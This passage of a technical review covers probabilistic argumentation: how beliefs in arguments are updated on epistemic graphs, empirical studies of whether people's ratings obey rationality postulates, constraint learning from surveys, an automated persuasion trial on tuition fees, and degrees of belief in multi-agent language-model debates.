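| 2 | 35 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 330 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 3,876 | 1.927 |
| 5 | 52,360 | 59.12 |

Six arguments have 766,480 distributions. Generating them would take about 14 minutes even if the time grew only in proportion to their number. Hunter and Polberg meant the prover as a baseline for later systems and planned to translate the constraints into propositional clauses.

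*Automated Reasoning with Epistemic Graphs Using SAT Solvers* (Hunter, 2022) took up that plan to determine beliefs in some arguments from given beliefs in others. A SAT solver is a program that searches for a truth assignment satisfying a propositional formula. Four atoms per argument, one for each share of belief, are enough to encode the five-point scale. To find which values of p(A) are consistent with the premises of the earlier derivation, p(B) > 0.5 and p(A) + p(B) ≤ 1, one adds p(A) = 0, p(A) = 0.25 and so on in turn, and runs the solver on each version. It finds solutions for 0 and 0.25 and none for the three higher values. A solver can also decide entailment, since a conclusion follows exactly when the premises and the negation of the conclusion have no solution together. The search can still take exponential time in the worst case, but the solver does not have to list every distribution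 before it starts.

### Moving to the nearest distribution

People in a discussion may report a new degree of belief without becoming certain of anything, and conditioning has no rule for this. Conditioning can also break a constraint such as p(A) + p(B) ≤ 1. If an agent believes each argument to degree 0.5 and gives probability 0.25 to accepting both, the constraint holds at first. Conditioning on A then raises belief in A to 1 and leaves belief in B at 0.5, so the total is 1.5.

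Hunter, Polberg and Potyka (2018), in *Updating Belief in Arguments in Epistemic Graphs*, treat an update as a search for the nearest acceptable distribution. The input is the current distribution P, the constraints of the graph and some new formulas. The output is whichever distribution P′ satisfies both the constraints and the new formulas at the smallest distance from P. They consider two distances, each a sum over all possible worlds w:

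- least squares, the sum of (P(w) − P′(w))²;
- Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P′(w) log(P′(w)/P(w)).

(They print the second formula with P and P′ exchanged. In that order the distance is infinite whenever the update rules out a world that had positive probability, so no update to certainty would have a nearest distribution.)

Any update that minimises such a distance has several properties by construction. The result satisfies both the constraints and the new information, and there is no result if the two conflict. Equivalent formulas produce the same result, and repeating an update changes nothing. Updating with a tautology also changes nothing if the agent's beliefs already satisfied the constraints.

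Whether there is exactly one nearest distribution depends on the language.

| The constraints and new formulas contain | A nearest distribution exists | It is unique |
|---|---|---|
| inequalities with ≤, ≥ or =, joined by "and" | always | always |
| the same, also joined by "or" | always | not always |
| negations or strict inequalities as well | not always | not always |

The entries in the first two rows assume that the formulas are satisfiable together. The second row applies, for example, when an agent believes A to degree 0.5 and the new formula is p(A) ≤ 0.3 ∨ p(A) ≥ 0.7, because 0.3 and 0.7 are equally near to 0.5. The third row applies if the new formula is p(A) ≠ 0.5 instead. A degree of 0.51 satisfies it, but 0.501 is nearer, and there is always a degree nearer still.

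When candidates tie, Hunter and colleagues suggest applying a tie-breaking rule, letting the user choose, or keeping all the candidates. They suggest replacing strict inequalities with non-strict ones that leave a small gap, such as p(A) ≤ 0.49 ∨ p(A) ≥ 0.51. To find the candidates, one rewrites the formulas as a disjunction of conjunctions, solves a separate problem for each conjunction and compares the distances. The number of conjunctions can grow exponentially.

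### Distances between worlds and between arguments

In the running example, two arguments, A and B, have no arrow between them. If the agent becomes certain of B, the 0.4 total probability of the worlds without B must move to the two worlds with B. Least squares divides it equally, adding 0.2 to each. Kullback–Leibler divergence divides it in proportion to the probabilities those worlds already had, which gives the same result as conditioning on B.

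| World | Before | Least squares | Kullback–Leibler | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| {A} | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {B} | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| ∅ | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief in A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.7 |

*Polynomial-time Updates of Epistemic States in a Fragment of Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation* (Potyka, Polberg and Hunter, 2019) uses the same numbers, with the arguments swapped, to criticise both distances. The arguments are unrelated, so certainty about one should not change belief in the other.

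The criticism is fair for least squares but less so for conditioning. A and B are not quite independent in the running example, so the agent treats B as slight evidence against A, regardless of the graph. If we start from the independent distribution instead, conditioning leaves belief in A at 0.7, while least squares still lowers it to 0.42 + 0.2 = 0.62.

The last column shows a two-stage update, which Hunter and colleagues introduced to avoid such side effects. The first stage uses only beliefs in single arguments and finds the distributions that change them least, measured by the sum of the absolute changes. Each argument can be given a weight to make some beliefs harder to change than others. Many distributions usually tie, so the second stage selects the one among them whose probabilities for worlds are closest to those in the original distribution.

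We can work through one two-stage update by hand. Terry, another passenger on the train to which Jack and Jill objected so differently, has these constraints:

- p(A) + ½p(B) + ½p(C) ≤ 1;
- p(A) + ½p(B) + ½p(C) ≥ p(D);
- p(B) ≥ 0.65.

Here A is the argument that the train will arrive at 2 pm, B that it usually runs late, C that it seems slow today, and D that the app lists it as on time. Terry's initial degrees of belief in these are 0.45, 0.65, 0.2 and 0.5, respectively. A fellow traveller then reports that the app does list the train as on time, so p(D) becomes 1.

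1. The first two constraints now require p(A) + ½p(B) + ½p(C) to be exactly 1. It is 0.45 + 0.325 + 0.1 = 0.875, so it must rise by 0.125.
2. Raising belief in A by 0.125 is enough. Raising belief in B or C instead would take a change of 0.25, because each counts only half.
3. With equal weights, the smallest total change therefore raises belief in A to 0.575 and leaves B and C alone.

Later the train slows down and p(C) becomes 1. The first constraint now limits p(A) to 1 − 0.325 − 0.5 = 0.175, and belief in D can stay at 1.

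The one-stage least-squares update gives stranger results. After the report about the app, belief in C rises from 0.2 to 0.36, so good news from the app makes Terry more inclined to think the train is slow. In a variant, Terry first becomes certain that the app lists the train as on time and that the train is not slow. When the train then slows down, belief in D falls from 1 to 0.5, although the constraints would have allowed it to stay at 1. It falls because Terry had given probability 0 to every world containing C, and all the probability must now move to those worlds. Least squares spreads it as evenly as the constraints allow, which erases the earlier belief in D. This explanation is simpler than that of Hunter and colleagues, who interpret the fall as Terry no longer being sure what the app's listing means. Conditioning cannot handle this case either, since it is undefined on an event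 that had probability 0.

The two-stage update, however, can ignore connections that the agent does recognise. Suppose the four worlds, in the order of the table, have probabilities 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0.3. The agent is then certain not to accept B without A, and conditioning on B raises belief in A from 0.7 to 1. The two-stage update keeps belief in A at 0.7, which gives probability 0.3 to a world that the agent had ruled out. The update is reasonable only if the constraints express every connection that matters. For instance, if they included p(A) ≥ p(B), certainty about B would require certainty about A.

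### Polynomial-time updates

Two distributions can assign the same belief to each argument and still respond differently to a least-squares update over worlds. The distribution just described and the running example both give 0.7 to A and 0.6 to B. If belief in B drops to 0.5, belief in A stays at 0.7 in the running example but falls to 0.65 in the other distribution. Storing one number per argument is therefore not enough to compute the update.

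Potyka and colleagues solve this by changing the first stage to minimise the sum of the squared changes in belief in single arguments. For linear atomic constraints, exactly one set of new degrees minimises this sum, and it depends only on the old degrees. One can therefore update the n degrees directly, in polynomial time, and get the same result as the two-stage update of any distribution that has the old degrees.

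For example, suppose an agent believes A to degree 0.7 and B to degree 0.6, then notices that they conflict. Coherence requires the total of 1.3 to fall to 1. If change is measured by absolute differences, taking 0.3 from A alone is as large a change as taking 0.15 from each. With squared differences, the even split is the smaller change, at 0.045 against 0.09, so the new degrees are 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. If the running example was the starting distribution, the second stage gives 0.25 to {A, B}, 0.3 to {A}, 0.2 to {B} and 0.25 to the empty set. The agent is now coherent but still gives probability 0.25 to accepting both arguments. Ruling this out would require the constraint p(A ∧ B) = 0, which is outside the fragment.

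Using squared changes also brings back part of the problem that the two-stage update was meant to remove. In the train example, the required rise of 0.125 is spread across A, B and C, giving 0.533, 0.692 and 0.242. The app's good news again makes Terry slightly more inclined to think the train is slow.

Potyka and colleagues apply the method to a dialogue about student fees between an automated system and a person. It contained 13 arguments, so the update needs 13 numbers instead of 8,192. The person's belief in the system's opening argument, A, rose from 0 to 0.19. To explain the rise, they assume that belief in an attacked argument equals 1 minus the average belief in its attackers, and that the person reports degrees of 0.08, 0.91, 0.975 and 0.95 for the unattacked arguments L, M, E and K. The other beliefs follow step by step:

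| Argument | Attackers | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| I | L | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 |
| J | M | 1 − 0.91 = 0.09 |
| G | I and J | 1 − 0.505 = 0.495 |
| D | G | 0.505 |
| H | K | 0.05 |
| F | H | 0.95 |
| C | D, E and F | 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 |
| B | C | 0.81 |
| A | B | 0.19 |

The result matches the observed 0.19, but the match is weak evidence for the update method. The scenario is hypothetical, and the constraints and the four reported degrees determine every other belief, so the earlier beliefs and the choice of distance do not affect the result.

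### Modelling a reluctant listener

These updates are meant for systems that try to persuade people, for example to stop smoking. The system presents an argument, the user replies with a degree of belief, and the system updates its model of the user to choose its next move. The model fails if a reply contradicts its constraints. For example, one constraint might be p(B) + p(C) ≤ 1, where B is a worry about gaining weight and C is a worry about losing it. If a user strongly believes both, no probability distribution satisfies the constraint. The constraints then need revising, which Hunter and colleagues leave for later work.

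Predicting a listener's reply raises a different difficulty. Requiring *success*, the property that the new beliefs satisfy the new information, amounts to assuming that the listener accepts whatever the system says, but real listeners may resist. *Delegated Updates in Epistemic Graphs for Opponent Modelling* (Hunter, Polberg and Potyka, 2019) describes three parents who doubt that a flu vaccine is safe because they think it contains mercury. A doctor tells each parent that the children's version has none. One parent then somewhat agrees that the vaccine is safe, another accepts the point about mercury but still thinks the vaccine is unsafe, and the third rejects the point and becomes even more opposed.

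A delegated update accounts for such differences by adding parameters, such as the listener's tiredness or the length of the conversation. It adjusts the task to these parameters and uses ordinary update functions for part of the computation. In one example, a system suggests going to the gym to a user who wants more exercise. An ordinary update would set belief in the gym argument to 1. If the parameters show that the user is tired, the delegated update sets it to 0.2 instead, so the system can predict in advance that a walk in the park would be a better suggestion.

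Hunter and colleagues focus on a version that first computes the beliefs an idealised listener would have after the update, then sets how far the real listener's beliefs move towards them. A simple rule could be to move halfway, so that a belief of 0.4 becomes 0.6 when the idealised belief is 0.8.

The adjusted beliefs may break the listener's own constraints. Suppose someone believes an argument to degree 0.8, then comes to believe a new attacker to degree 0.9. Coherence would lower belief in the target to 0.1. If the listener fully adopts the attacker's new degree but lowers belief in the target only halfway, the target ends at 0.45 and the two degrees add up to 1.35, above the limit of 1. Hunter and colleagues therefore no longer require the result to satisfy the constraints or the new information. They also relax the rule that tautologies change nothing, because a doctor who answers "Is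 the vaccine safe?" with "It is or it isn't" may well create doubt. They still want every satisfiable update to have exactly one result.

This makes the model more realistic but much harder to refute, since with enough parameters almost any reply can count as resistance or susceptibility. A prediction tests the model only if the parameters are fixed before the listener answers. Hunter and colleagues expect to choose them from data such as earlier replies and the behaviour of similar people, but leave the method to future work.

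## Do people's beliefs in arguments obey these constraints?

A system that predicts a listener's beliefs needs constraints that real people's beliefs satisfy, and finding those constraints takes experiments. In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter asked people to judge two written dialogues about flu vaccines. One discussed whether hospital staff need the vaccine, and the other whether it is safe for children.

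### Sixty-nine readers and two dialogues

Polberg and Hunter recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept only those who passed tests of language, attention and comprehension. They collected 40 sets of answers for each dialogue from 69 participants, 11 of whom judged both.

Each dialogue had five steps. The table paraphrases the dialogue about hospital staff and adds the attacks that Polberg and Hunter intended, which the participants did not see.

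| Step | Statement | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: hospital staff don't need flu shots | |
| 1 | B: staff often meet the virus, so a shot would help keep them healthy | A |
| 2 | C: the virus travels only through the air, so a mask is enough | B |
| 3 | D: the virus also spreads by touch, so a mask is not enough | C |
| 4 | E: the vaccine works by giving people flu, which is unreasonable | B |
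| 5 | F: the vaccine only has side effects that resemble flu | E |

At every step, participants rated their agreement with each statement so far on a seven-level scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and explained their ratings. They also judged whether each statement was a reason for or against the earlier ones. Polberg and Hunter converted the seven levels into the probabilities 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, and usually treated "don't know" as 1/2.

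These ratings could not have violated the axioms of probability, because any degrees between 0 and 1 for single arguments fit some belief distribution. The experiment therefore tests the postulates about attacks, but not whether people's degrees of belief behave like probabilities. Testing that would also require ratings of combinations, such as "both B and D".

### Which postulates held

For each postulate, Polberg and Hunter calculated the share of the five steps at which each participant satisfied it, then averaged these shares. The averages are therefore not percentages of people who satisfied the postulate.

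Participants often satisfied rationality, which forbids believing both an attacker and its target. Polberg and Hunter describe the rate as similar to the 78 per cent that Ariel Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus had found for conflict-freeness in an earlier study. Participants less often satisfied coherence, which requires the two degrees of belief to total at most 1. For example, someone who agrees with an attacker (5/6) and somewhat disagrees with its target (2/6) satisfies rationality but violates coherence, because the total is 7/6. Few participants were certain of unattacked arguments, as foundation requires, but many more satisfied semi-foundation, which only requires not disbelieving such arguments. Justifiability, which combines coherence, foundation and semi-optimism, hardly ever held.

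A rate of about 78 per cent is less impressive when compared with the 63 per cent that random answers would average over the five steps. If someone picks one of the seven levels at random for every statement, the chance of agreeing with both A and B at step 1 is 3/7 × 3/7, or about 18 per cent, so rationality holds 82 per cent of the time. By step 5 there are five attacks, and rationality holds 46 per cent of the time.

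Indecision also makes the constraints easier to satisfy, since someone who answers "neither agree nor disagree" throughout satisfies both rationality and coherence. Participants were less decided about the children's vaccine, which Polberg and Hunter think partly explains why they adhered to rationality more in that dialogue.

### A verdict that changes at every step

Polberg and Hunter give no overall rate for Dung's semantics, but their other results imply a strict limit on it. In the dialogue about hospital staff, 90 per cent of participants agreed with B at all five steps, and the other 10 per cent disagreed at all five.

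On the intended graph, whether B is classically acceptable changes at every step. B is acceptable at step 1 but not at step 2, because nothing attacks C. It becomes acceptable again at step 3, when D attacks C, unacceptable at step 4, when E appears, and acceptable at step 5, when F attacks E. At steps 2 and 4, no admissible set contains B, so at most 10 per cent of participants can have conformed to any of Dung's semantics. Complete extensions must also include B at steps 1, 3 and 5, so nobody conformed to the complete semantics throughout.

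Not all of these people seem unreasonable. Anyone who already knew that flu spreads by touch had a good reply to C before D appeared. Participants often gave reasons of their own in their explanations, and when Polberg and Hunter added these to the graphs the participants had described, the rates for eight postulates rose significantly. These postulates included foundation; discharging, which requires a believed attacker for every disbelieved argument; and trusting, which requires belief in an argument whose attackers are all disbelieved.

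### One dialogue, many graphs

Participants also disagreed about which arguments attacked which. In the dialogue about hospital staff, no more than half identified all the intended attacks at any step, and only 30 per cent did so at the last step. At step 1, 18 of the 40 participants saw B as a reason against A, and 18 saw it as a reason for A.

Some of these answers are probably mistakes, and Polberg and Hunter suspect that the task was confusing at first. Other answers make sense because some participants took "need" to mean "be required to", and on that reading A and B don't conflict. These participants agreed with both because they thought hospitals shouldn't force staff to have the shot, but that those who choose it will benefit. Seven people agreed with A at every step and only four ever disagreed with B, so at least three agreed with both throughout.

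Unstated premises also caused problems in the other dialogue. One speaker tries to reassure the other by saying that manufacturers removed a mercury-based preservative from the children's vaccine years ago, but some participants took this as an admission that the preservative had been harmful.

One can treat the share of participants who described each graph as that graph's probability, as in the constellations approach. At step 1, the graph with an attack and the graph with a support each get 0.45, and the other answers share 0.1. Hunter and Noor (2020), in *Aggregation of Perspectives Using the Constellations Approach to Probabilistic Argumentation*, develop general methods for combining people's views of a graph into such a distribution. The distribution describes the group, so a probability of 0.45 for the attack doesn't mean that any one participant was 45 per cent sure of it.

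The intended graphs contained no support relations, but participants reported many. In 84 per cent of the answers about D and B, participants treated D as a reason for B. Dung's theory can explain this as defence, since D attacks C, which attacks B. Defence doesn't explain the most common answer about E and C, given 44 per cent of the time, that E supports C. E (vaccines cause flu) doesn't defend C (masks are enough), although both count against B. Participants may only have meant that E and C are on the same side, but a graph with only attacks can't represent that either.

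Most participants used at least four levels of agreement during a dialogue, so the labels "in", "out" and "undecided" would lose some of what they reported. In an earlier experiment by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, which Polberg and Hunter review, confidence in a conclusion fell when a counterargument appeared and rose when someone rebutted the counterargument, but stayed below its original level. A three-valued labelling misses this difference because it marks the argument "in" both before the attack and after the rebuttal. These results support using degrees of belief, but other numerical scales could record them just as well as probabilities.

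### When does a violation count against a postulate?

Violations of a postulate are direct evidence against it if it is meant to describe people, but not if it is a norm, just as mistakes in long division are not evidence against arithmetic. A norm still needs a justification, though, and it is harder to justify if people who violate it have good reasons and stand by their beliefs after reflection. It is therefore worth checking which violations could have other explanations.

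*Missing arguments* can explain violations of foundation, discharging and trusting, because the reader may think of an attacker for an argument that nobody attacks in the dialogue. They cannot explain violations of rationality or coherence, because these postulates concern one attacker and one target at a time, so adding arguments to the graph doesn't remove the violation.

Misread attacks seem unlikely to explain most of the failures of coherence, although a different reading of the dialogue can explain any one violation, as with the word "need". When Polberg and Hunter tested participants against the attacks each had reported, coherence did not improve significantly, and rationality held less often than on the intended graph. Participants who had mostly recognised the intended links did satisfy rationality more often.

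*Coarse scales* can both hide violations and create them. Suppose people choose the level nearest to their real degree of belief. Because the seven levels are symmetrical around 1/2, two degrees that total at most 1 are still coherent after rounding, except perhaps when a degree lies exactly halfway between two levels. But rounding can hide a violation of coherence, since two degrees of 0.55 total more than 1 and both become 1/2. It can also create a violation of discharging. Someone who believes an attacker to degree 0.55 and its target to degree 0.4 satisfies the postulate, but the recorded values of 1/2 and 1/3 violate it. Reluctance to choose "strongly agree" would also produce violations of foundation.

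Coherence therefore seems to be a poor description of how people rate arguments. It is still a reasonable norm for arguments whose conclusions contradict each other, provided that people use the ratings to express degrees of belief. They may not always do so, since a person can "agree" with an argument because it makes a fair point, and can reasonably think that both sides have made one.

### Learning constraints from surveys

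Another option is to let the data supply the constraints. Hunter (2020), in *Learning Constraints for the Epistemic Graphs Approach to Argumentation*, does this with answers from two published surveys, and Chi (2022), in *A Filtering-based General Approach to Learning Rational Constraints of Epistemic Graphs*, explains and extends the method. One survey concerned political attitudes in Italy. The other, from Spain, concerned the use of Wikipedia in university teaching and included these statements:

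- I: my colleagues think well of using Wikipedia;
- U: my colleagues use Wikipedia;
- R: articles in Wikipedia are reliable.

The researcher first chooses a target statement and the statements that might influence it. Each respondent's answers then suggest a rule. Someone who gives I, U and R the degrees 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3 suggests

p(I) ≤ 0.5 ∧ p(U) > 0.5 → p(R) ≤ 0.5.

The algorithm keeps rules that pass three tests. In Chi's experiments, a rule's conditions had to apply to more than 40 per cent of respondents, and its conclusion had to be true of more than 80 per cent of those respondents. This second figure, the rule's confidence, also had to be higher than the share of all respondents for whom the conclusion was true. Dividing the confidence by that share gives the lift. The algorithm then removes rules with unnecessary conditions.

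When Chi ran Hunter's method on five target statements, the average confidence ranged from 0.83 to 0.96, but the average lift was only between 1.03 and 1.16. For the target with a confidence of 0.96, the lift was 1.03, so about 93 per cent of all respondents gave the predicted answer anyway. Such a rule mostly reflects a popular opinion and is little evidence of how one belief influences another. The data also compare different people at one moment, so they cannot show that someone who changed their mind about U would then change their mind about R.

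Chi worries that learned rules may reproduce common errors, and so discards answers that conflict with the argument graph. The respondent above is discarded because Chi labels U as a support for R, and this respondent believes U but disbelieves R. But it is rational to think that one's colleagues use an unreliable encyclopedia. The mistake is more likely in the support label, and discarding the answer removes evidence that the label is wrong.

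The algorithm learned about the same number of rules with and without the filter (for one target, an average of 15.7 and 15.3). Chi concludes that most people's beliefs agree with the graphs. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because a rule survives the filter if even one remaining respondent suggests it, and the algorithm still uses the discarded answers to calculate the rule's confidence.

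### A trial of automated persuasion

In *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021) don't require the people in their model to follow any principle of rationality, because they want to predict how people will respond.

They wrote 146 arguments about the £9,000 annual fee at British universities, using material from online forums and newspapers, and divided them into 13 groups. For each group they recruited 80 people, who rated every argument on a slider from −5 to 5. They told people to consider both the information in an argument and its reasoning, which is close to what Hunter and Thimm mean by the probability of an argument. In further surveys, they asked people to identify the concerns each argument raised, such as student finances or fairness, and to rank those concerns.

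In the trial, an automated system argued against each participant's opinion. People who wanted to keep the fee heard arguments for abolishing it, and the others heard arguments for keeping it. Hadoux and colleagues compared two versions of the system:

- The advanced version simulated possible continuations of the dialogue. It looked for moves that would make the participant likely to believe its main claim and that would address the participant's concerns.
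- The baseline version used the same arguments and the same rules of dialogue, but chose its counterarguments at random.

The advanced version was more persuasive. This is evidence that modelling the listener helps, although random choice is a weak baseline. The two versions differed in their use of both beliefs and concerns, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of beliefs from that of concerns.

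The trial does not test the postulates either. Hadoux and colleagues put every argument in a different group from its attackers so that people would judge each one separately. The ratings show how widely people believe each argument, but not whether those who believe an attacker also believe its target.

### Degrees of belief in language models

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, by Giovannelli and Kent (2026), describes debates between language models that attach a strength between 0 and 1 to each assumption, piece of evidence and claim. After every change, the program ensures that no claim is stronger than the weakest item it depends on. This would be a law of probability if a claim's strength were the probability that the claim and everything it depends on are true. The claim alone can be more probable than the weakest item, as in Prakken's example of Bart,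 who may be healthy without liking cycling.

The strength of a debater's overall thesis is the average strength of its n supporting claims multiplied by n/(n + 1), so a thesis that rests on one certain claim has strength 1/2, and a second certain claim raises it to 2/3. This strength is not a probability in either sense. Because the program enforces these rules, we cannot tell from the debates whether language models would follow them unaided. Testing that would require asking a model about attackers, targets and their conjunctions separately, and leaving its answers uncorrected.
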